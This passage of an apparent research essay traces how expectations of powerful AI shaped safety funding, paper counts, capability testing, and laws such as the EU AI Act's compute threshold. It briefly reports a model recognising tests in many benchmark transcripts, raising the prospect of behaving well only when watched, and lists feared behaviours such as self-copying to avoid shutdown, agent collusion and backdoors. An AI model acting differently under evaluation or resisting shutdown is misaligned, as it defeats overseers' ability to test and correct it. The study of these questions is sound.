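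Ahmed explained in Overthink's *Episode 101* that the team began by looking at the Future Fund and at 80,000 Hours, a website that advises people on careers that do good. They concluded that several overlapping groups had become one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where they did the work, this community sustains itself through web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

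Careers advice, forecasts, papers and prizes each supply something a research programme needs. Careers advice supplies recruits. 80,000 Hours told its readers that AI risk was important, tractable and neglected, and its job board directed them to OpenAI, Anthropic and eventually the British government. Forecasts supply urgency, because a student who expects AGI in five years has little reason to start a six-year doctorate on something else. Papers turn a general fear into a technical problem people can work on, and if researchers post them on a forum, others may build on them very quickly. Prizes attract people the funder has never heard of.

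In September 2022, the Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its estimates of when AGI would arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. The fund would pay for a change in either direction, because its grants depended on those estimates. FTX went bankrupt two months later, before the fund awarded the prize.

Researchers can take a funder's money without sharing its expectations. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that some computer science professors used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of a semester's teaching and thought of the money as "just a grant that I got from somewhere". They still spent the semester on a question the donor had chosen. Ahmed also said that forum users had advised one another not to mention a project's link to effective altruism, and contrasted this with the disclosures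 other fields require when an industry pays for research.

The study explains how an idea can move from a forum to a laboratory, but it is qualitative, so it cannot establish how many researchers changed subject because of the community. Ahmed's interviews with people who work on alignment were part of a separate study. The reviewing was also unusual. The editors of the special issue told Hendrix that its contributors had reviewed one another's papers, after reviewers elsewhere objected that some of the papers were too negative or generalised too much about people. A safety researcher could fairly reply that this arrangement is rather insular too.

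The community hardly replied. When someone posted the paper's abstract on a forum popular with alignment researchers, the few comments were mostly about its long paragraphs, and one reader could not find the main point. Frazier (2024), a law professor who directs a centre on AI risk, gave a fuller answer in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*. Frazier pointed out that the people worried about AI come from many countries and professions, which makes it hard to dismiss them as an exclusive set. But Frazier counts people who never joined the community, such as the philosopher Luciano Floridi, so some of the diversity comes from the definition. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the research literature, also found that safety research extends well beyond existential risk. That is compatible with Ahmed's account if the community she describes produced only part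 of the literature.

Some criticism has come from Transformer, a news site whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published there, accepts much of the charge. It reports the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. One reason was that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

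### Counting the grants

A database published in July 2026 for a genealogy of the AI safety field lists 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, including grants, papers and the founding of organisations. Each entry has a year, a source, a research subject and the compiler's confidence in the entry. The sources include funders' announcements, government pages, non-profits' tax filings and archived copies of defunct websites. The compiler also wrote programs to count papers on a large preprint server by searching titles and abstracts for key phrases.

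The genealogy lists 79 grants totalling about $764 million. Roughly $128 million of this falls in 2014–2019, about $59 million in 2020 and 2021, $242 million in 2022 and 2023, and $335 million from 2024 to mid-2026. Two grants from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, make up two-thirds of the 2014–2019 total. It promised OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and gave $55 million in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University.

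The compiler acknowledges that the data have limits. Recent years have more entries partly because the compiler searched them more thoroughly. The database links each grant to a funder and a subject, but does not list recipients in a form that anyone can add up. It also mixes private gifts with government budgets, some of them announced but not yet spent. The compiler keeps about $268 million of venture capital for safety start-ups separate because those investors want a return. The database omits companies' spending on their own safety teams, which may well exceed some of the sums recorded.

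The largest entries turn out to measure different things:

| Funder | Recorded amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $177 million | Selected grants, far short of its yearly totals |
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million | £100 million announced in 2023, plus a later programme of alignment grants |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $144 million | The fund's yearly totals, 2020–2025 |
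| Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), UK | $74 million | The £59 million budget of one programme, Safeguarded AI |
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 million | A budget of C$50 million over five years |

The British figures match what the government and ARIA announced, but they are commitments. OpenAI and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences also contribute to the alignment grants, so not all of the $159 million is public money. The entry for Coefficient Giving is much too low. Transformer reports that Coefficient has given more than $205 million to groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024, which is more than the genealogy lists for it across all years. The compiler has a second series, based on Coefficient's yearly totals, that reaches about $304 million by 2024, but leaves it out of the $764 million total to avoid double counting.

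This gap matters for one of the genealogy's main findings, that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The finding holds for money announced in 2023, when the British government's £100 million (about $125 million) exceeded the roughly $88 million that Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave together. The order is less clear from 2024 onward. Those two donors have given at least $264 million since then, while all the other government entries in the database total about $214 million, some of it spread over four or five years. Adding the British institute's running costs, which the compiler puts at about £50 million a year, could put governments back in front. The safer conclusion is that government funding rose within about two years from very little to roughly the same scale as philanthropy.

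Some public money also followed private money. The US National Science Foundation's $20 million programme on safe learning systems, which the genealogy counts as government funding, included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. University researchers who would never have applied to an effective altruist donor could apply to a federal agency for part of the same money.

### How dangerous-capability testing became a programme

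Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities went through most of the promise-requirement cycle in about four years. The cycle began when catastrophe-focused critics warned that future models would be able to help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or copy themselves onto other machines to avoid being shut down. No model could do these things reliably in 2022, so nobody could study the resulting harm. But researchers could give a model the separate steps of such a task and see how far it got.

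In 2022 Beth Barnes started a small group to do this at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI employee Paul Christiano. The group tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 and later became an independent organisation, METR. At this stage a few worried people had chosen to do this work, and the genealogy records no grants specifically for the tests.

AI companies turned warnings about dangerous models into requirements by promising to act on them. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards before its models passed certain levels of dangerous ability. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish similar frameworks with thresholds for severe risk. A threshold is useless unless someone can tell when a model has crossed it, so these companies needed tests, and governments that wanted to hold them to their promises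 needed their own testers.

Then the money came. The genealogy records about $97 million for evaluations, nearly all of it in 2024 and 2025:

- $76 million came from the Canadian, Australian, American and European bodies that governments had set up or expanded to oversee advanced AI.
- $10 million came from Schmidt Sciences.
- $9.2 million came from the AI Safety Fund, which belongs to an industry association, for tests involving biology, hacking and AI agents.
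- $1.5 million came from Coefficient Giving.

The true figure is higher. The compiler files the British institute's founding budget under "field-building", although testing models is one of the institute's main jobs. The genealogy also does not list the Audacious Project, a group of donors through which METR announced $17 million in funding in 2024.

The tests soon developed a fault. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested in 16 to 26 per cent of the benchmark transcripts examined, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations. If a model behaved well only when it suspected a test, its results would be misleading. Funders had already begun to treat the reliability of testing as a research problem. The grant from Schmidt Sciences, for example, was for the "science of evaluations", or research on how to test models properly.

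This cycle may have no natural end. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety researchers have to show what a system cannot be made to do, whereas most AI researchers only have to show what it can do. As with the missile shield's software, no finite set of tests can rule out every failure, so each failed search for a dangerous ability is a reason to search harder. A funder can reasonably pay for this indefinitely, much as hospitals never finish testing for infection, but a lack of findings will not by itself end the programme.

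On 13 April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on 30 April. The critics had correctly expected models to gain this ability, and the institute was ready to detect it because governments had acted on that expectation.

The order of events does not prove that expectation alone caused the spending. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, shortly before governments began to pay, and gave officials direct evidence of what AI could do. Governments also had other motives. When Britain announced its £100 million, it cited building its own AI capability as well as safety. The earlier warnings probably had the most effect on how the money was spent, because officials who suddenly wanted to act on AI found a small group that already had a list of dangers, a way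 to test for them and people to hire.

### When papers and money part ways

Gebru wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (December 2022) that effective altruism's ideology was "driving the research agenda" in AI. If donors did this mainly through grants, papers on a subject should become common some time after grants for it do, but in the genealogy they often don't.

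Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is the most extreme case. The compiler's search found 69 papers on it from 2021 and 657 from 2025, but only $1.04 million in grants. The compiler calculated that interpretability produced about 37 times as many papers as would be expected from its grants at the field's average number of papers per dollar.

Much of that gap comes from the way the genealogy records money. AI companies such as Anthropic employ many of the best-known interpretability researchers, and their salaries are not grants. The compiler separately counts the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inside of models. About $84 million of the grants has no specific research subject, and $326 million is filed under field-building, which covers training programmes and fellowships whose participants may go on to study interpretability.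 Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, two academics who study language models, described the attraction in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

According to Transformer, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for one branch of interpretability "misguided" and attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. The low grant total makes it unlikely that earmarked grants were the main cause. His explanation could still be right, because a laboratory's leaders can direct research through hiring, and a fellowship can influence what its holder studies without specifying a subject.

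Governance research, on how governments and institutions should handle AI, shows the opposite pattern. In the compiler's series, its funding rose about 46-fold, from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, and grew faster than its output of papers. But governance researchers often write reports for their own institute's website or draft advice that they never publish, and a count of preprints misses both. The compiler also says that governance "exploded after ChatGPT", which overlooks the largest donor's grant to the Georgetown centre for AI policy work in 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. Spread over its five years, that grant alone was worth $11 million a year, more than the series shows for 2022.

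Safety research also grew while some of its funding shrank. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety peaked at $81.7 million in 2021. By 2024 it had fallen to about $28 million in its grants database, or about $50 million by its own estimate, which counts differently. The FTX Future Fund, which had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety in half a year, closed in between. Yet the number of safety papers, counting each paper once, rose from 351 in 2021 to 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. Some of those papers must have come from earlier grants, since research takes time. Others came from people who could now experiment on a chatbot cheaply, or who used the word "safety" because it had become common.

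Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of which answers are better, spread with hardly any help from donors after its early years. Christiano and Jan Leike, both known for their work on AI safety, helped to develop it in 2017. Companies adopted it because it made chatbots much more useful, and papers on it and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. The genealogy lists no separate grants for this work. The belief that AI could be dangerous helped to start the research, but sales of ordinary AI products probably did more to expand it.

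### Other reasons for a grant

Two funders with the same expectations can pay for different things because they value different things. Many effective altruists give great weight to people not yet born, so they believe extinction would destroy far more than the lives of everyone now alive, and even a small chance of preventing it can justify a large grant. An investor with the same forecast may buy shares instead. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which have supported groups concerned with present harms, have other values. A donor's grants alone therefore do not show how powerful the donor thinks AI will be.

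The three tests that 80,000 Hours uses help to separate expectation from other considerations. In their usual form, a funder multiplies three estimates:

1. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem.
2. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve.
3. Neglectedness is how large a percentage increase one more dollar would buy.

Together, the estimates give the good that one more dollar would do. The capability premise mainly affects the estimate of importance. A funder who lowers their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent will rate the problem a tenth as important. But if yearly spending on the problem rises from $10 million to $100 million, an extra dollar increases spending by only a tenth as much in percentage terms, and the case for giving it weakens by the same factor. A funder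 could therefore lose interest in a risk while still believing it is just as likely. Ahmed argues that AI safety is no longer neglected, which by the community's own method should have counted against further grants unless the other estimates had risen.

The same reasoning offers another explanation for the shortage of interpretability grants. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) examines which kinds of safety work companies are likely to do themselves, partly to help governments and philanthropists decide what else to support. If Anthropic will pay for a line of research anyway, a donor's money may do more elsewhere. The paper also considers whether an approach is promising, whether it might do harm, and who is best placed to do it. It suggests universities may be especially well suited to one kind of interpretability, which would be a reason to fund it there even if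 companies also do it.

Funders also depend on who applies. According to Transformer, applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners in safety research with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The supply of trained people limits which projects funders can support. A donor who wanted to study how a welfare office uses a chatbot would need sociologists with access to the office, but MATS mainly trains other kinds of researchers. The donors who fund safety research also pay for much of the training, and many applicants come because they already expect powerful AI, so the supply of researchers itself depends on funding and expectations.

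Personal connections probably matter too. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and the donor organisation Longview Philanthropy. Its founder and several researchers came from leading AI companies. METR grew out of Christiano's non-profit, and he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer found that people in the field generally seem to handle such ties in good faith, and a field that few others took seriously for a decade was bound to be close-knit. Alex Altair, an independent researcher choosing members for a new team, said it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger.

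Funders would rely less on such personal connections if they had better evidence about which research works. In a pilot study, Navaie checked whether ten alignment papers cited any independent test of their main claim, such as a replication by another team or an outside audit. None did, though nine discussed their own limitations. The sample was small and had only one reader, and Navaie is preparing a larger study. If the result holds, a grantmaker who wants to know whether last year's project succeeded usually has to ask the people who did it or their friends.

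## Which risks do published papers study, and which do they leave out?

Grant records show what funders wanted researchers to study, and published papers show some of what researchers went on to do. Several teams have counted and sorted the papers, and their results suggest that researchers write much more about AI models in the laboratory than about what happens when people use them, and that safety and ethics specialists seldom write together. It is harder to tell from the counts whether expectations about AI's power explain these patterns.

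### Before and after release

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared what companies and universities publish about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They gathered 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, then used a language model to sort these into eight categories by title and abstract. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided credit according to each institution's share of the authors.

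Research on AI risks can take place before deployment, by examining a model in the laboratory, or after deployment, by examining its effects in actual use. AI companies' safety papers increasingly focused on alignment and testing, which are mostly studied before release. Universities produced most of the research on ethics and bias.

Strauss and colleagues also searched the whole collection, including papers unrelated to safety, for words connected with high-stakes uses and liabilities, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They found such words in 4 per cent of company papers (67 of 1,527, after adjusting for shared authorship) and 6 per cent of university papers (217 of 3,578). Most papers about generative AI do not concern risk, so a comparison with the number of safety papers is more informative than these percentages. The companies published about one paper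 on a high-stakes subject for every four on safety, and the universities about one for every two. Safety made up a larger share of the companies' papers (16 per cent) than of the universities' (12 per cent), so the companies lack research on uses and effects rather than safety research in general.

The keywords were narrow. A paper counted as medical only if its title or abstract mentioned a hospital, a clinician or health insurance, so they could easily miss a study of a chatbot's advice to patients. The choice of categories also predetermined part of the result. One category, "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", included some research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users, although users encounter this flattery every day. Strauss and colleagues noticed this and counted such work separately. They found 6 company papers and 16 university papers on how AI influences behaviour,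 none of which dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

Published papers also don't include everything a company knows. Google DeepMind published far less in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps because it was keeping more results from its competitors. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the documents in which developers describe their tests of a new model.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They scored each document on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of the people who prepare data and moderate content. A document scored 0 for omitting the subject, 1 for mentioning it vaguely, 2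 for giving a concrete result and 3 for giving enough detail to interpret the result.

The developers' reports averaged 0.77, and the outsiders' work averaged 2.64. Part of that difference probably comes from the method, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for each subject. Almost every study they found therefore covered its subject in some detail, while a developer's report scored zero on every subject it skipped.

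The changes over time are more informative because they come from comparing developers' reports with one another. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The earlier quarter had only four models and the later one eleven, but the scores in between also fell. Scores for bias dropped too, then partly recovered in the last quarter of the sample.

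Only 8 per cent of the developers' reports covered data and moderation labour. Outsiders can test a finished model for bias, but those tests cannot show who labelled its data or what those people earned. This labour is the clearest candidate for undone science among the gaps in these counts, because the workers are an identifiable group with an obvious need for the research.

### Who writes with whom

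A risk can also go unstudied because it falls between two groups of researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, looked for such a divide between AI safety and AI ethics in papers from 12 computer science conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They started with more than 100,000 papers and kept 6,442 on either subject. They sorted these using 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". About 45 per cent of the papers contained only safety terms, 46 per cent only ethics terms, and fewer than 10 per cent both.

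Roytburg and Miller then measured homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. They calculated the share of co-author pairs in which both researchers belonged to the same group. With two groups of about equal size, that share would be around 50 per cent if people picked their co-authors at random, and 100 per cent if nobody wrote with anyone from the other group. They found that it was 83.1 per cent.

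That figure seems to leave out people who have written on both safety and ethics. The network includes only authors with at least two papers. Of these 4,564 authors, 1,233 had written only on safety, 1,003 only on ethics, and 2,328, just over half, on both. Roytburg and Miller also report homophily of 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. These percentages imply about 2.8 lines within safety and 2.1 within ethics for every line between the two fields, so 4.9 of every 5.9 lines, or 83 per cent, stay inside one field. This calculation leaves no lines for people who work on both.

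So the result describes how specialists choose their co-authors, and fewer than half of the regular authors were specialists. But it is easy to be counted as working on both safety and ethics. A single ethics term in one safety paper is enough, and the more someone publishes, the more likely that is. Roytburg and Miller have released their data and code, so someone could repeat the calculation with everyone included.

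Roytburg and Miller's summary also states that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the links between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors rather than papers. They traced chains of co-authors, in which A has written with B and B with C, and found that 88.1 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics researchers ran through the best-connected 5 per cent of authors. When they shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels at random, the share was still 86.4 per cent. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from a common pattern in research, in which a few people write with a great many others.

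The divide between safety and ethics researchers is modest. Within five steps along such chains, a safety researcher could reach 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers, compared with 21.5 per cent if the labels were random. An ethics researcher could reach only 15.0 per cent of other ethics researchers.

### What each field studies

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared the contents of 3,555 papers on AI ethics and AI safety, which reveal more about the subjects studied than co-authorship does. The ethics collection contained every paper from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018. No conference publishes only peer-reviewed safety research, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assembled a safety collection of similar size from an earlier review and from the work of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They compared the vocabulary of the two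 collections and sorted each paper by the risks and remedies it discussed.

| Almost only in ethics papers | Almost only in safety papers | In both |
|---|---|---|
| Racial disparity | Catastrophic risk | Models that nobody can explain |
| Facial recognition | AI agents that improve themselves | Unreliable benchmarks |
| Automated decisions that people cannot contest | Collusion between AI agents | Weak governance |
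| Management of workers by algorithm | Written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer | Missing information about training data |
| Data collected without consent | Hidden "backdoors" in a model | Malicious use |

Ethics and safety researchers often ask different questions about the same subject. When a bank's program refuses someone a loan, an ethics researcher may ask what explanation would let the applicant challenge the decision. A safety researcher is more likely to ask which parts of a model produce a certain kind of answer, and whether engineers can monitor or change them.

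Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model rate how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both. By this measure, 95.4 per cent of the papers were "disengaged". They define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but their scoring also includes papers that had no reason to mention those tensions, such as a paper on how a robot should cope with a faulty sensor. The ratings were also rather uncertain. Agreement between the model and the researchers was moderate at first, and became substantial only after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

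In 32 of the remaining 163 papers, the writers attacked the other field's position. In 72 they set the two fields' concerns side by side, and in 59 they tried to combine them. Much of this work was about whose values an AI system should follow. None of the 59 papers dealt with robustness, meaning a model's ability to withstand errors and attacks, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did. Only six of the 163 covered the possibility that several AI systems, each safe on its own, could be dangerous together.

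A count like this can't reveal a risk that nobody has written about, because the categories came from the papers themselves. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) avoided this problem by deciding beforehand what they expected to find. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of peer-reviewed research for papers on AI and existential risk, catastrophic risk, extinction or loss of control, and read the 81 that fitted. Among other things, they asked what each author assumed about the world in which a dangerous AI would appear, such as who would own it, where the chips and money would come from, and what governments would be doing.

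Almost none of the papers discussed this. Most described AI as a separate agent whose abilities would keep growing. In one exception, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that progress would run into resource shortages and physical limits on shrinking transistors. In another, the writer compared uncontrollable AI to companies, which already manipulate people to earn a return on capital.

The omission matters more for some claims than for others. Proving that a certain kind of agent would resist being switched off does not require knowing who owns the data centre. But one of the 81 papers predicts that humanity will lose control by 2100 at the latest, and that prediction needs some account of how the machine would get its chips and electricity, and why its owners would keep it running.

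Bareis and colleagues suspect "strategic ignorance", but they could not establish a motive from what the authors left out. They also had no comparison group, so they do not know whether authors in AI ethics pay more attention to infrastructure. Their search terms favoured papers that use the language of existential risk, so a study of market power in the AI industry would have appeared only if it used the same language. They acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere.

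### What counts as a safety paper

A wider search gives a very different picture of safety research. For their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They ended up with 383, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group was about problems with noise and outliers, such as an image classifier failing when a picture is blurred. The smallest, "undesirable behaviour", included the papers on existential risk.

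This is good evidence that many people who never mention extinction work on making AI safe, but weaker evidence about the balance of the whole field. The search stopped in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the research on advanced AI first appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers tied to a very particular application, because they wanted lessons that applied to AI in general. That rule would remove a study of how one hospital's staff use one program, which is the kind of research Strauss and colleagues found to be scarce.

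In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a definition that would remove the boundary. They count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI. They think most safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but that these researchers treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal in practice. By this definition, Buolamwini and Gebru's study of programs that misjudge the sex of darker-skinned women is safety research, and the two communities that Roytburg and Miller mapped belong to a single field.

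Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument over the term "AI safety" matters because the boundary of a field influences what its members read, whom they work with, and whom governments consult as experts. If officials who want advice on "AI safety" invite only people who study catastrophic risk, they may hear little about risks from AI in welfare systems or hiring.

However, a broad definition of safety makes paper counts less informative. If a company publishes a hundred papers on stopping users from tricking its chatbot and none on bias, it has published a hundred safety papers under the broad definition, and the total doesn't show that bias is missing. The definition is more useful for deciding who should take part in the discussion than for measuring what they have studied, which requires a separate count for each subject.

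### Do expectations explain the gaps?

Strauss and colleagues blame the shortage of post-deployment research on commercial incentives and what they call "x-risk" ideology. Their claim about ideology is plausible, since people who expect a model to act on its own goals have good reason to examine the model, which they can do before release, while people who worry about careless buyers have to study the buyers. But Strauss and colleagues support the claim with a short history of ideas and don't test it.

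Their own figures provide better evidence for commercial incentives. The universities published 2.3 papers for every company paper. On misinformation the ratio was almost 7 to 1, and on medicine almost 6 to 1. On accuracy, which covers invented facts and coding errors, the universities published 28 papers and the companies 24. Customers complain when a chatbot makes things up, so a company gains by solving that problem. It gains much less from publishing a study of how its product helps spread misinformation.

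Reuel and colleagues heard similar reasons when they interviewed ten people from organisations that develop AI models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that the political climate led the company to play down bias. Another thought that developers had stopped reporting environmental costs because the subject had become touchy and they did not want to look bad. Sensitive content received the most consistent attention because, interviewees said, business customers fear embarrassment. None of these reasons depends on a belief in superintelligence. However, ten people are a small sample, and employees may not notice an assumption that everyone around them shares.

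Companies have records of how people use their chatbots, yet they devote a smaller share of their papers to high-stakes uses than universities do. Lack of data therefore cannot explain the gap in the companies' research, though it may explain what universities leave out, since outsiders rarely see how people use a commercial chatbot. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies fear lawsuits, because someone suing over a product could use its logs as evidence that it manipulates people or leaks private data.

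Some subjects are also easier to measure than others. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that researchers know more about how to measure sensitive content, while most of the other social impacts are "fairly nebulous". This helps explain why privacy scores poorly, but not why environmental reporting declined, because developers had already shown they could do it.

Reuel and colleagues scored individual developers, and those scores allow a rough test of the effect of expectations. The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, while the heads of Meta and the French company Mistral did not. If fear of catastrophe drew developers' attention away from present harms, the signatories' reports should score lower than those of Meta and Mistral.

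| Developer | Head signed the statement | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | Data and moderation labour | Average of all seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 1.30 |
| Meta | No | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.75 | 0.00 | 1.18 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 1.47 | 1.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic | Yes | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Mistral | No | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

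Google has the highest average score and Mistral the lowest, but five companies are too few to support a conclusion, and they differ in size, customers and many other ways. Reuel and colleagues also excluded tests for dangers such as biological weapons, so their scores cannot show whether developers that do more of that testing report less about bias.

A more serious difficulty is that all five companies are building AI in the hope that it will be powerful. Comparing developers who all expect powerful AI could miss the effect of that expectation entirely, even if the effect were large. Detecting it would require comparing, for example, researchers' publications before and after they came to expect AGI soon, or the publications of teams with the same employer and budget but different forecasts. None of these counts includes information about what the researchers believed.

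The papers' subjects give some indirect evidence that expectations shape which risks get studied. Few people would study collusion between AI agents, or machines that redesign themselves, unless they expected machines to become capable of such things, so expectations explain much of why those subjects are in the literature. They explain much less well why developers stopped publishing their energy use. A simpler reason, given in the interviews, is that the figures made developers look bad.

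## How do expectations enter law and public institutions?

Regulation can make AI developers test for harms they would otherwise ignore, as one of Reuel and colleagues' interviewees suggested. Lawmakers can change what companies study by naming a risk in a law. They usually have to choose the risks before anyone knows what the next models can do, so they rely on beliefs about future capabilities.

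### From Bletchley to two renamed institutes

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union declared that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration also mentioned bias, privacy and human rights, but the organisers had planned the summit around the dangers of "frontier" models. Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, objected to that emphasis while she was in Britain for the summit. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) quotes Harris asking "is that not existential for her?" about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit photographs.

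Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes that week. The British institute tested whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and whether they could act without supervision. It also tested for bias, for example by checking whether a language model's career advice varied with a young person's sex and family background.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It added a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and images of child abuse. In June the US Department of Commerce turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks, such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for security flaws and hostile influence in foreign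 models.

Both governments still expected AI to be powerful. Both bodies still test the most capable models for help with weapons and hacking, and the British one still studies loss of control and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. The main reason for caring about powerful AI shifted from a danger that all countries share towards national security and competition. The British mandate also dropped bias, but a belief in superintelligence poorly explains that change, since the belief was already present when the institute tested for bias. A more likely reason is that Britain wanted to stay close to the new American administration, which regarded much work on bias as censorship. The American centre does measure one kind of slant. In September 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models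 did.

### Ten to the twenty-fifth

The EU's AI Act shows how an expectation becomes a legal rule. The European Commission's original proposal, in April 2021, classified AI by its use. A program that ranks job applicants would face strict rules, and a spam filter would face almost none. This left no obvious place for a model like GPT-4, which can do both jobs. In 2023 the European Parliament and the Spanish government, which was chairing the talks among member states, proposed stricter rules for the most powerful models themselves.

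The talks stalled on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept this, according to Bareis (2023). The three governments argued in a joint paper that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*. They preferred a code of conduct under which companies would publish data sheets on their models, including the results of bias studies. Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models* reports that companies would face penalties only after repeated breaches.

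Critics who focus on present harms often argue for regulating uses too. In this case, that approach would have spared the companies that build the models. Morrison Foerster's *Interpreting the EU’s Political Agreement on the AI Act* attributes the French and German position to fear that their own developers would fall behind.

The negotiators settled in December 2023 on a new legal category, "systemic risk". Under the Act, a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

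1. It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. It can spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model.

Officials cannot easily measure "high-impact capabilities", so the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Above 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication), they presume that a model has such capabilities, as the European Commission's *Article 51* explains. Engineers estimate the total with a rule of thumb:

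training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it is trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens requires just over 10^25 operations. At that scale, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

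A developer can challenge the presumption by trying to show that a model above the line does not have dangerous capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the line, using criteria that include its number of users. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) gives DeepSeek's R1 as an example of a model that might need to be designated. R1 rivalled leading American models in early 2025, but by the rule of thumb, training the model DeepSeek built it on took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold.

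A computation threshold is practical because a company can estimate its computing use before training starts, and officials can check the figure against the company's chips and electricity use. But the threshold is only useful while computation predicts capability. One of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, calls for officials to adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

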